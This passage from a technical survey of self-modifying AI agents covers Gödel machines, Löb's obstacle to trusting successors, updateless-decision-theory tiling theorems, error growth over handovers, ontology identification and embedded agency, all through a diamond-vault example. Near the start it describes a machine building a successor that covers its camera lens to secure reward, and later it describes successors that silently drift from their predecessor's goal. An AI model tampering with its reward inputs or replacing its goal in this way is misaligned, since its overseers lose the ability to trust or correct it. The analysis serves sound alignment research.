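Here s is the state of the hardware, Env is the state of the environment, μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment, and T is the end of the machine's life. The function takes Env as an argument, so a designer could write a goal about the world into it. But each reward r(τ) arrives as an input to the machine. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory are both 1, assuming that only external inputs can change those bits. This assumption stops the machine from writing the reward into its own memory, but not from arranging for the right inputs to arrive. If the machine were rewarded for a "quiet" reading and covering the lens had no drawback, it could prove that C is an improvement on A and build it.

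A Gödel machine also rejects every change that it can't prove is an improvement. Some of these changes will be improvements even though this can't be proved from its axioms, and others will have proofs that it has no time to find. Schmidhuber is not worried, because he thinks humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. He seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. People regularly adopt a new tool because it has worked well for others, and the diamond machine might reasonably trust N after ten thousand successful nights. Today's self-improving systems work more like this. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that they have replaced the proof requirement with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

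The target theorem is about the consequences of a rewrite. If the axioms are true, the successor has higher expected u, which is a stronger result than the absence of an objection. But the successor, like the two-line box, need not contain u or keep improving itself.

### The Löbian obstacle

The proof becomes much harder when the successor also chooses its actions by proof, because the predecessor needs to know that whatever the successor proves will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

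Their basic agent has a goal G that a course of events either meets or fails to meet. For the diamond machine, G could be "the diamond is in the vault in the morning". The agent also has a *theory* T, a set of axioms and rules for proving things. It takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G", written b → G. Suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T′.

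1. The predecessor doesn't know which action the successor will choose. It knows only that T′ will have proved b → G for that action.
2. To approve the successor, it must therefore prove in T that, for every action b, if T′ proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. If T′ is the same theory as T, this is a claim that T's own proofs can be trusted.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.
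5. So T could approve an exact copy of the agent only if it already proved b → G for every action b, including handing the diamond to a thief.

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose a theory T containing arithmetic proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some sentence φ. Adding not-φ to T as an axiom gives a larger theory, which can prove that T does not prove φ. T does not prove φ exactly when adding not-φ to T leads to no contradiction, so the larger theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the larger theory must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

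*Tiling Agents*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appeared, describes the obstacle as an agent's inability to trust its descendants in one way. The agent would like to prove that every conclusion they reach will be true, but Löb's theorem prevents this when all the agents share the same axioms.

The agent can still approve a successor with a weaker theory. Suppose level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, level 1 adds the axiom that whatever level 0 proves about reaching G is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 3 can approve a successor at level 2, which can approve one at level 1, which can approve one at level 0. The level 0 agent can't approve another at its own level, so the line of full-strength successors ends after three handovers, even though the vault is no harder to guard. A designer can start at level 1,000,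 but each handover still uses up a level.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical ways around this. One uses an endless sequence of theories, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Theory n assumes that theory n + 1 is sound unless n encodes a proof that standard set theory is inconsistent. An agent can check any particular n, so each agent can approve a successor that uses the next theory. Another approach, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, so every generation can use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff accept that these methods only partly solve the puzzle. In the first, for example, an agent trusts its successor because of a fact about set theory that has no bearing on the vault.

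Complete trust in one's successors can also be a mistake. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button eventually. It reasons that it needn't press the button today, because its successor will take an action only after proving that the action will lead to a press. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox, and a way around Löb's theorem has to avoid it.

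*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* also extends the formalism to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. In such an environment, the successor learns facts that its predecessor did not have, and needs them as extra premises in its proofs. If K is the set of sentences that the successor accepts because of what it has sensed, it may take action b when T′ and K together prove b → G. The predecessor can't list K in advance, so it has to establish both that the successor's reasoning is sound and that whatever the successor adds to K will be true. Logic alone can't establish the truth of K, because that depends on the sensors. C would add "there is no thief" to K because of the picture over its lens, and could then give a valid proof of a false conclusion.

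When the camera is unreliable, the diamond machine can safely add little to K. After an alarm, it can add "the camera read alarm", but not "there is a thief", which has a probability of only one half. A sound theory cannot prove from either camera reading that the diamond will be safe if the machine does nothing. A lockdown provably keeps the diamond in the vault, so the proof-based machine locks down every night. This gives it an expected U of 0.8, although 0.954 is achievable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer only a crude extension to probabilities and expected utility, and leave the general problem open.

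When the approval rule works, the predecessor knows that the actions its successor chooses will lead to G. But G is a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise, so N and a successor that locks down every night could both pass, and the rule gives no reason to prefer N.

### Tiling with expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not prove that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues offer several tiling results, which they describe as mathematical sketches. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they still judge options by their prior beliefs after an observation.

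In this model, a policy π assigns an action to every observation, and some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a particular way to certain other observations. Every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. The *effective policy*, eff(π), replaces each self-modification in π with a pretence and includes the responses that the modification would have forced, so an observer cannot distinguish it from π.

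The first assumption is *Policy Fairness*. If two policies have the same effective policy, the agent expects the same utility from both:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2),\ \text{ then }\ E_P[U\mid \pi^*=\pi_1]=E_P[U\mid \pi^*=\pi_2]$$

As before, P is the prior and π* is the agent's actual policy. The assumption rules out worlds that reward or punish an agent for how it is built. It fails in the case of the watchman who inspects the successor's utility function, and in the case of the program that heats the processor and damages the diamond. It holds in Omega's case because Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would do.

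By Theorem 1, UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy under Policy Fairness. To prove this, take any self-modifying policy π and let e be eff(π). Since e contains no self-modifications, eff(e) is e itself. So π and e have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modifications.

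This theorem covers world-based utility functions directly, unlike the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. U is a random variable, so it can depend on hidden states, and the agent never needs to observe U. The agent may still modify itself when it is indifferent, but the new policy is then worth exactly as much as the old one by the agent's own prior.

Demski and colleagues are still dissatisfied with the result, because one maximisation settles everything and the agent never has to trust one of its decisions when making another. The method is also impractical. With N's camera, a policy is a table with 2^1,000,000 rows, and UDT 1.1 has to choose among all such tables before its first action.

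UDT 1.0 is a better test of the Vingean Principle because it chooses one response at a time, while uncertain about its other responses. As the red and green button problem showed, however, it can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if a policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then after every observation o the agent also judges the single action π(o) to be at least as good as π*(o). The button problem violates this assumption because two green presses are the better policy, but an agent that expects its other press to be red prefers red for this press.

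By Theorem 2, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. If it did strictly prefer one at some observation, its actual policy would contain that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the policy would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the harmless action that replaces the self-modification would then be just as good at that observation, which contradicts the strict preference.

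This comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. Policy Coordination already guarantees that the agent's separate decisions are good when taken together, without the agent having to think about how it makes them. Demski and colleagues say that the agent's trust rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

### Valuing a decision before making it

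Their third theorem requires the agent to reason about its own decision rule. Each self-modification may now force only one response, and that response can't be a further self-modification. Suppose that in the evening, at observation o, the diamond machine considers a change that would force it to take an action ā at a later observation ō. For example, it might hard-wire a lockdown after an alarm. The proof compares this with leaving the later decision open:

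1. Hard-wiring ā is worth the same as pretending to do so while already being disposed to take ā later. This is a fine-grained version of Policy Fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions, one for o and one for ō.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best action now combined with "whatever a joint maximisation would select at ō". This step is an assumption called *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
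4. What the joint maximisation would select at ō is also what UDT 1.0 would select there by itself. This is an assumption about coordination, called *Action Coordination*.
5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so "and later I do what UDT 1.0 selects" adds nothing to what it already believes. Leaving the decision open is therefore at least as good as hard-wiring it.

The agent needs to know only what rule will select its action at ō, not which action that will be. This is the sort of reasoning the Vingean Principle requires.

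However, step 3 assumes a great deal. *Argmax* is the mathematical term for the option at which a quantity is highest. In symbols, with α standing for the action at ō that belongs to the best pair, the assumption is

$$\max_a E_P[U\mid \pi^*(o)=a,\ \pi^*(\bar o)=\alpha]\;\ge\;\max_{a,a'}E_P[U\mid \pi^*(o)=a,\ \pi^*(\bar o)=a']$$

On the right, the agent considers concrete actions such as "lock down". On the left, it has only a description of the later action, "the best one". The assumption requires the agent to value this description at least as highly as the action it picks out. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

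The assumption fails if the agent has any doubt about its own calculations. Suppose the diamond machine thinks there is a 1% chance that it will miscalculate after an alarm and do nothing. It expects an alarm with probability 0.18, and after one, a lockdown is worth 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Leaving the decision open therefore lowers expected value by 0.01 × 0.18 × 0.3, or 0.00054. Even this tiny loss makes the machine strictly prefer to hard-wire the lockdown.

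*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a note posted online and so best treated as provisional, replaces the assumption with a weaker one: the description may be worth up to ε less than the best concrete pair. The proof uses the assumption only once and its other steps stay the same, so the agent may prefer a self-modification by at most ε. In the example, ε would be at least 0.00054.

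The note then describes an agent that learns by testing hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies a pair of actions and the reward they should bring, and the agent drops it if the reward falls short. As a result, the agent's average error over the first T rounds approaches zero as T grows. The other steps of the original proof also assume that the agent is never wrong about its own maximisations, and the note gives conditions under which the average of those errors approaches zero too.

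An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making large errors. An agent that made a serious mistake in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and every later power of ten would make only four in its first thousand rounds. This may be acceptable for ordinary decisions, but one bad self-modification can do lasting harm. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences.

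The learning result also requires the agent to observe its rewards, but the diamond machine never observes U. It can compare its estimates with later ones, but both come from the same prior and the same model of the camera. If that model is wrong in the way C's is, more rounds will not correct it. The result therefore suits an agent with a percept-based goal much better than one that cares about the diamond itself.

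The note also assumes that what the agent does at one observation carries no information about what it does at another. An example from the note shows why this matters. One action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent chooses at another observation, and a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in both cases. But if the agent believes that taking the first action goes with the bad choice elsewhere, and taking the second goes with the good one, it will compare 0.2 with 0.8 and take the second. Without the assumption, the agent can settle for a weaker kind of optimality, or the designer can require it to explore. Exploration is risky when there is only one diamond, and a realistic agent may want to remove the requirement.

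These theorems show that the predecessor has little or no reason to change how it will decide later, not that a successor optimises U. By the predecessor's probabilities the two are nearly equivalent, because it has little or no reason to change its later decisions only if it expects them to be about as good as any it could force. But if its prior is badly wrong, it can perfectly trust a successor that does badly.

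### Learning what more computing power is worth

Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) considers a related problem for agents that have limited hardware but can increase their own resources. An agent that chooses by calculating the results of each option can't calculate what it would do with a much faster processor, because it would need that processor to finish the calculation. It could therefore fail to see any value in the upgrade.

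Hibbard proposes that the agent learn the value of its actions from its own history. It scores each past action by the utility that followed, with later utility counting for less. It then learns a model that predicts these scores from the history and the action, and takes the action with the highest predicted score. The agent in this sense models itself, since the scores depend on how it acted afterwards.

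Such an agent can value computing power without knowing how it would use it. Suppose the diamond machine has averaged 0.93 on nights with a slow processor and 0.95 on nights with a faster one. A model that fits this record may predict a higher score still for an even faster one, just as someone might expect to work better after a good night's sleep without knowing what the work will be.

For a goal about the world, it matters where the scores come from. If the machine records what it believed at the time, nights on which an unnoticed picture covered the lens will score better than ordinary nights, and the model will learn that covered lenses are good. The machine can avoid this by scoring past nights again using everything it knows now, including that there was a picture. (A later paper of Hibbard's considers how self-modelling agents could avoid corrupting the source of their rewards.)

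This kind of trust is justified only to the extent that future upgrades resemble past ones. A record of faster processors supports trust in another faster processor, but provides much less evidence about N, which works in an entirely different way. The record also doesn't guarantee what the successor's goal will be. The machine has learned that certain changes tend to precede high scores, and a successor with a slightly different utility function might have the same record so far.

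### Small errors over many handovers

Real agents will also make mistakes when they choose. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the model of Everitt and colleagues to study four kinds of slightly imperfect agent. An agent may choose actions that are not quite the best, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too low a discount factor γ (the number by which it multiplies utility for each step of delay).

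An *ε-optimiser* is an agent of the first kind. It chooses an action whose expected utility is at most ε below the best available. Let π₁ be its initial policy, let π_t be the policy in charge at step t, and let h be the history up to that point. Tětek and colleagues prove that

$$E\big[Q(h,\pi_t(h))\big]\;\ge\;E\big[Q(h,\pi_1(h))\big]-\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

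To prove this, suppose the policy in charge at step t is worse than the best one by δ on average, measured from step t onwards. At step 1, the agent discounts this loss to γ^(t−1)δ. Since the agent is an ε-optimiser, the discounted loss can be at most ε, so δ can be at most ε/γ^(t−1). The other limit, 1/(1 − γ), is the most utility that can be lost.

The permitted loss therefore grows exponentially. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can get from any step onwards is 10. The loss can be about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44, and all 10 after 66. With γ = 0.99, the most it can get is 100, and it can lose all of that after about 917 steps. An agent that keeps its decision procedure, and so keeps making choices within ε of the best, loses at most 0.01 from any step onwards.

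If ε is 0, the permitted loss is 0 at every step, which gives the result of Everitt and colleagues with a much shorter proof. The result does not hold even approximately for a small positive ε. The agent can then install a successor that will behave terribly in the distant future, because the harm, viewed from the first step, looks smaller than the errors the agent is prone to make.

The actual loss can also be much larger than the bound, because the bound limits only the expected loss. Suppose one possible first percept has probability ε(1 − γ), and the agent installs a successor that gets no utility after that percept. The expected loss is less than ε, so an ε-optimiser can make this choice. If the percept arrives, the successor loses all future utility, however small ε is.

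The other three imperfections are less dangerous in this respect:

| What is slightly wrong | Most that the agent can lose | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at first, 10 after 66 steps |
| Utility function, by at most ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any time |
| Beliefs about the next percept, by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at any time |

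An agent with the wrong discount factor can lose a lot of value, but self-modification doesn't make this loss grow either. Suppose an agent can have a utility of 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 at every step after that. With γ = 0.9, it chooses the first option. If the correct factor is 0.99, it has given up a value of about 93 for one of about 7.

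These agents do not deteriorate, because each optimises its own utility function perfectly. If that function is slightly wrong, the agent will choose successors that are optimal by it, so they will be as wrong as the agent but no worse.

Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that a typical agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any step, that modifications have no direct effect on the environment, and that no human corrects the agent. They also note that the deterioration is harmless if one really cares less about later utility, since the loss, discounted to the first step, is never more than ε. It becomes serious if designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

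The errors here can grow, unlike those in the weakened tiling theorem, where ε did not. That theorem concerns a single decision about whether to modify, whereas Tětek and colleagues follow a series of policies and measure the loss from the point of view of a later step. Both results can hold for the same agent. It may come within ε of maximising expected utility at every choice, yet after enough handovers its successor may not be maximising it at all.

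An agent that knew it could make mistakes might be more cautious about modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues suggest future research on this, but in their model the knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent would make equally large errors when it reasoned about its errors.

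## When the successor models the world in different terms

U assigns a number to each state in the diamond machine's model of the world. So far every candidate successor has used the same states, but a more capable one might not. It may have learned that some of those states don't exist, or that what looked like one state is really several.

Candidate G has B's camera, which is right 99% of the time, and a more detailed model. In the predecessor's model, the diamond is the only stone that can be in the vault. G knows that jewellers sometimes return a replica after cleaning a stone, so it splits "diamond kept" into "original kept" and "replica kept". It gives the replica a probability of 5% whether or not there is a thief.

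U doesn't define a utility for replicas. Suppose G assigns them zero. The expected utility it calculates for each action is then 95% of what B would calculate, so G ranks its actions as B does and behaves the same way. G calculates its own expected utility as 0.9774 × 0.95, or about 0.929, compared with the 0.954 reported by A, the exact copy of the predecessor.

If the predecessor built whichever candidate reported the higher number, it would build A. But G protects the stone better, since it misses a tenth as many thieves and scratches the stone needlessly a tenth as often. Its figure is lower only because its model includes a misfortune that A's model leaves out. A fair comparison has to score both policies in G's terms, with the same value for a replica:

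| Value of a replica, compared with the original | G's policy | A's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.929 | 0.906 |
| Half as much | 0.953 | 0.930 |
| The same | 0.977 | 0.954 |

G's policy is better in every row. The misleading comparison sets the 0.929 in the first row against the 0.954 in the last.

### Mapping new states onto old ones

If an agent replaces its model of the world while its goal still refers to the old model, it faces what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal is no longer defined. An agent with a percept-based goal, such as AIXI, avoids the crisis because its possible percepts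 stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds such goals unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world.

His solution is to translate each new state into the old terms and score the translation. Let M₀ be the old model and M₁ the new one, each with a finite list of hidden states. A map φ gives every new state s a probability distribution over the old states, and the utility of s is the average

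$$(U\circ\varphi)(s)=\sum_{s_0}\varphi(s_0\mid s)\,U(s_0)$$

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states can't matter. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should match them almost exactly.

He therefore looks for a pair of maps, φ from new to old and ψ from old to new, that let each model simulate the other as well as possible. To predict the effect of an action a in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the old model's transition probabilities, and translate the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about percepts. If T is a model's table of transition probabilities and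 O its table of percept probabilities, the best maps minimise

$$\sum_a\Big[D(T_1^a\,\|\,\psi T_0^a\varphi)+D(T_0^a\,\|\,\varphi T_1^a\psi)\Big]+D(O_1\,\|\,O_0\varphi)+D(O_0\,\|\,O_1\psi)$$

Here D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between corresponding columns of two tables. This is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is 0 when they are the same. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words, because the tables in his printed formula don't have compatible dimensions.)

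In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result:

| New square | Old square it maps to |
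|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility function is 1 at the new right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the third of the four original squares, the fourth of the five new squares would have utility 1 and the middle one 0.496.

For G, the method can fail to distinguish the original diamond from a replica. Suppose that a thief would take either stone as readily as the other, that a lockdown scratches both, and that the camera can't tell them apart. Exchanging the labels "original" and "replica" then leaves every transition and percept probability in G's model unchanged, so for any best map there is an equally good one with the two exchanged. The method may treat both stones as the old diamond or pick one arbitrarily, but it has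 no basis for preferring the original. G's 95% doesn't provide one, because the formula doesn't use the probabilities of the starting states.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and he meant the paper to begin discussion of the subject. The method is too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's possible percepts and actions never change, which rules out a successor with a new kind of sensor.

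### Finding the diamond in a learned model

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call the general problem *ontology identification*. They ask how to find the ontology of a given goal within a given model of the world, and which kinds of model allow this at all. Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. *Ontology identification*, a reference article, discusses it for an imaginary diamond-making agent that has such power and faces few other difficulties.

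The best-known example is also about diamonds. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Soares imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond, which they define as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. They write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model of the world. Then the system develops nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no atoms as basic objects. The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome scores the same.

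Such a system may still act on the old physics. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 0.999 and the old physics 0.001. Under the new physics all actions are worth the same, so the remaining 0.001 determines what it does. It will act as if carbon atoms were basic objects, regardless of what happens to the real diamonds. Alex Mennen's version of AIXI relied on the same arithmetic to ignore programs that print "quiet" without simulating a diamond, which was useful because those programs really had no diamond in them.

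The designers can't prevent this by giving the system the right physics at the start. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that the world looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, and that today's theories may also be mistaken or incomplete.

Ideally, a system should work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms its programmers had in mind. Soares suggests it could keep its original training examples and, whenever it finds a better model, work out again what the labels in those examples refer to. He thinks this approach is promising but far from a usable method. He suspects the approach will require a better understanding of models with several levels, because people rarely think about the things they value atom by atom.

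Hibbard builds this kind of search into the utility function, since his agent has to match the designer's specification to some structure in its learned model. The specification may be a text description, an image, a recording or mathematics. The designer can omit it only if the environment is completely known in advance, as in chess, because the utility function can then refer directly to the environment's states.

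In the toy world where an agent guesses a hidden variable, for example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". This works only because the learned model has exactly one such variable. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for matching specifications exists.

Whether G's model contains one match or two depends on the specification. A photograph of the diamond matches both the original and the replica, but "the stone dug up at a certain mine in 1905" matches only the original. These descriptions are equivalent in the predecessor's model, so a designer using that model has no reason to prefer either. Hibbard also allows the match to change as the agent learns, so what the agent scores can change even though the specification stays fixed.

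### Goals that refer to unobserved things

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, traces such failures to the way goals depend on models. He uses an ideal agent that maximises expected utility as a simplified stand-in for a human. Most of the variables in the agent's model are *latent*: the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. For people, these include trees, cars and other people's happiness. The agent's utility function takes these latent variables as its inputs.

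People want others to be happy in reality, not just to believe that they are, so the inputs to a person's utility function can't be that person's own estimates. The inputs can't be complete physical descriptions of the world either, because people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs appear to be real things, picked out by a model that may be wrong about what exists. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist.

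The *pointers problem* is the problem of specifying which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth wrote about an AI that tries to help a human, but a successor that takes over its predecessor's goal faces the same problem. It can evaluate the goal using its predecessor's model, but that model may predict the world badly, and the goal may be undefined in a better one.

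Asking the person whose goal it is doesn't avoid the problem. An AI could show the person pictures from different possible worlds and ask for a ranking, but the person might not notice an atrocity that the pictures don't show. The AI could instead describe its possible actions, but the person's model of the world may not include some of them, just as a medieval peasant's would not have included genetic engineering. Watching what people do doesn't reveal everything they value either, because they may care about strangers whom their choices will never affect.

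Wentworth doesn't think the problem always has a solution. If G learned that the vault had never contained any stone, nothing in it would correspond to the predecessor's diamond. But he thinks some latent variables correspond to structures in the world. Even an alien with a completely different model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others, and so find the pattern that people call "tree".

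### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. They note that people, and separately trained neural networks, often seem to arrive at similar concepts. In their setup, two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable Λ is a function of the second agent's variables, whatever those are.

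Λ has to meet two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The first condition, *mediation*, is that once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. The second, *redundancy*, is that either part of the world is enough to determine Λ, so the entropy H of Λ given either part (the remaining uncertainty in bits) is zero. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. It can be measured in any small region, and once it is known, one region provides no further information about another that is well separated from it.

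The second agent's variables, Λ′, must also satisfy mediation, which means that they explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Suppose Λ were still uncertain after Λ′ was known. X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ, so learning X₁ would then provide information about X₂. Mediation by Λ′ rules this out, so Λ′ must determine Λ.

Conversely, the first agent has this guarantee only if Λ is a natural latent. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything it shares with X₂. The second agent could equally use X₂. If Λ is guaranteed to be a function of whatever the second agent uses, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is redundancy.

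Both results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice as much uncertainty, about 0.12 bits.

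Suppose the diamond machine's vault also has a scale and a light beam. Each almost always shows correctly whether a stone is on the stand, and their errors are independent. In the predecessor's model, "the diamond is there" is then an approximate natural latent over the two records. If G makes the same predictions about the records, and its own variables explain why they agree, then G's variables must determine the predecessor's variable almost exactly. De Blanc's map runs in the same direction, from new states to old. His method searches for a map, and the theorem guarantees that one exists for this variable.

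The variable G recovers, however, is whether a stone is on the stand, because the scale and the beam respond to a replica as they do to the original. The distinction between original and replica is not a natural latent over these records. G starts with 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether the stone is the original, and neither record reduces it. So the theorem guarantees a translation of the old concept but does not determine whether that concept included replicas.

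The conditions are also hard to meet. Redundancy requires each observation alone to almost settle whether there is a thief, but a single reading from the 90% camera leaves 0.26 of the original 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Two batches of 500 readings with independent errors would be enough. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some fact can be determined from each observation separately and the two observations are independent given that fact. The agents must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and must make the same predictions about them. An agent often adopts a new model because the old one predicted badly, but the theorem covers only what the old one predicted correctly.

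Wentworth and Lorell add that, even where natural latents exist, agents still have to find out which words refer to which of them.

### Is it still the same utility function?

On one view, G has the same goal as its predecessor, expressed in a better vocabulary. This is convincing for carbon, since a jeweller who learns that carbon nuclei have six protons doesn't start to want something new. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong gives the simpler case of a car painted a slightly different colour, which is obviously still a car. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could define U on one model and have a fixed procedure translate it to every other model the agent might adopt. The agent would then have a single complete utility function from the start, and its goal wouldn't change when it learned more.

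The opposing view is that whoever chooses the translation is choosing values. Suppose G can ask the jeweller to make sure that the stone in the vault is the original. Opening the vault for him lowers expected utility by 0.02, so G's expected utility would be 0.957 however it counted replicas. G should call him if replicas count for nothing, because its expected utility is otherwise 0.929, but not if they count as much as the original, because it is then 0.977 without him. G breaks even if a replica is worth about 0.59 as much as the original. U doesn't determine whether a replica is worth more or less than that, because all of these translations agree with U about every state in the predecessor's model.

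The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, which attaches values to events, makes G's reports easier to compare with A's but doesn't settle the matter. It requires the desirability of "diamond kept" to equal the weighted average of the desirabilities of its two parts. If an undamaged stone keeps its old value of 1 and a replica is worth 0, the original must be worth 1/0.95, or about 1.053. As long as the average stays at 1, G rates its prospects without the jeweller at 0.9774, whatever a replica is worth. But infinitely many pairs of values have that average, and whether G should call the jeweller depends on which pair it uses.

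*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a similar puzzle about systems that learn to translate from a limited set of examples. If translating correctly requires understanding human values, and the examples only answer factual questions, where does the information about values come from? One reader answered that it comes from assuming that there is a true boundary between the cases. That seems right for carbon, where the new physics explains why the old concept worked so well. The answer is much less plausible for replicas, since nothing in the vault makes one boundary truer than another. Armstrong likewise says it is really not clear what to do in extreme changes of ontology.

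The predecessor ranks the candidates, but only in its own terms. It is certain that any stone in the vault is the diamond, so it expects the jeweller's visit to lose 0.02 for no benefit. It therefore prefers the version of G that counts replicas fully, at 0.977, to the version that gives them no value and calls the jeweller, at 0.957, and it prefers both to A. If it had any doubt about its model, it could not rely on this ranking, because it would have to decide what a replica is worth, and U does not specify that.

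## When the agent is part of the world it judges

Every candidate so far has been separate from the vault, receiving readings from it and acting on it. Suppose another candidate, H, cools its processor by pressing it against the diamond, which conducts heat better than any metal. The diamond is then both part of the successor and the thing that U scores. Building H changes the world that U scores, so the predecessor can't settle what the world is like before asking how well H would act in it.

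AIXI's formula has no term for H, since it separates the agent from the world program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI's actions respond to its percepts, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy that chooses those actions.

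A world program can still describe some handovers. It might specify that, after a certain action, the vault ignores AIXI's outputs and follows D's rule instead. AIXI would then evaluate D as part of the environment, as it would a lock. This works for any successor that a world program can simulate, which excludes an exact copy of AIXI.

### One mixture for actions and percepts

The most direct fix is to remove the boundary from the agent's beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence and assumes that the same program generates both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this agent would fail.

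The change affects how the agent learns. AIXI gives a hypothesis more weight when it predicts the percepts well. Joint AIXI also gives it more weight when it predicts the agent's own actions well, including the action now under consideration. If ν is a hypothesis, h the history and a that action, the new weight is

$$w(\nu\mid h,a)=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h,a)}{\sum_{\nu'}w(\nu')\,\nu'(h,a)}$$

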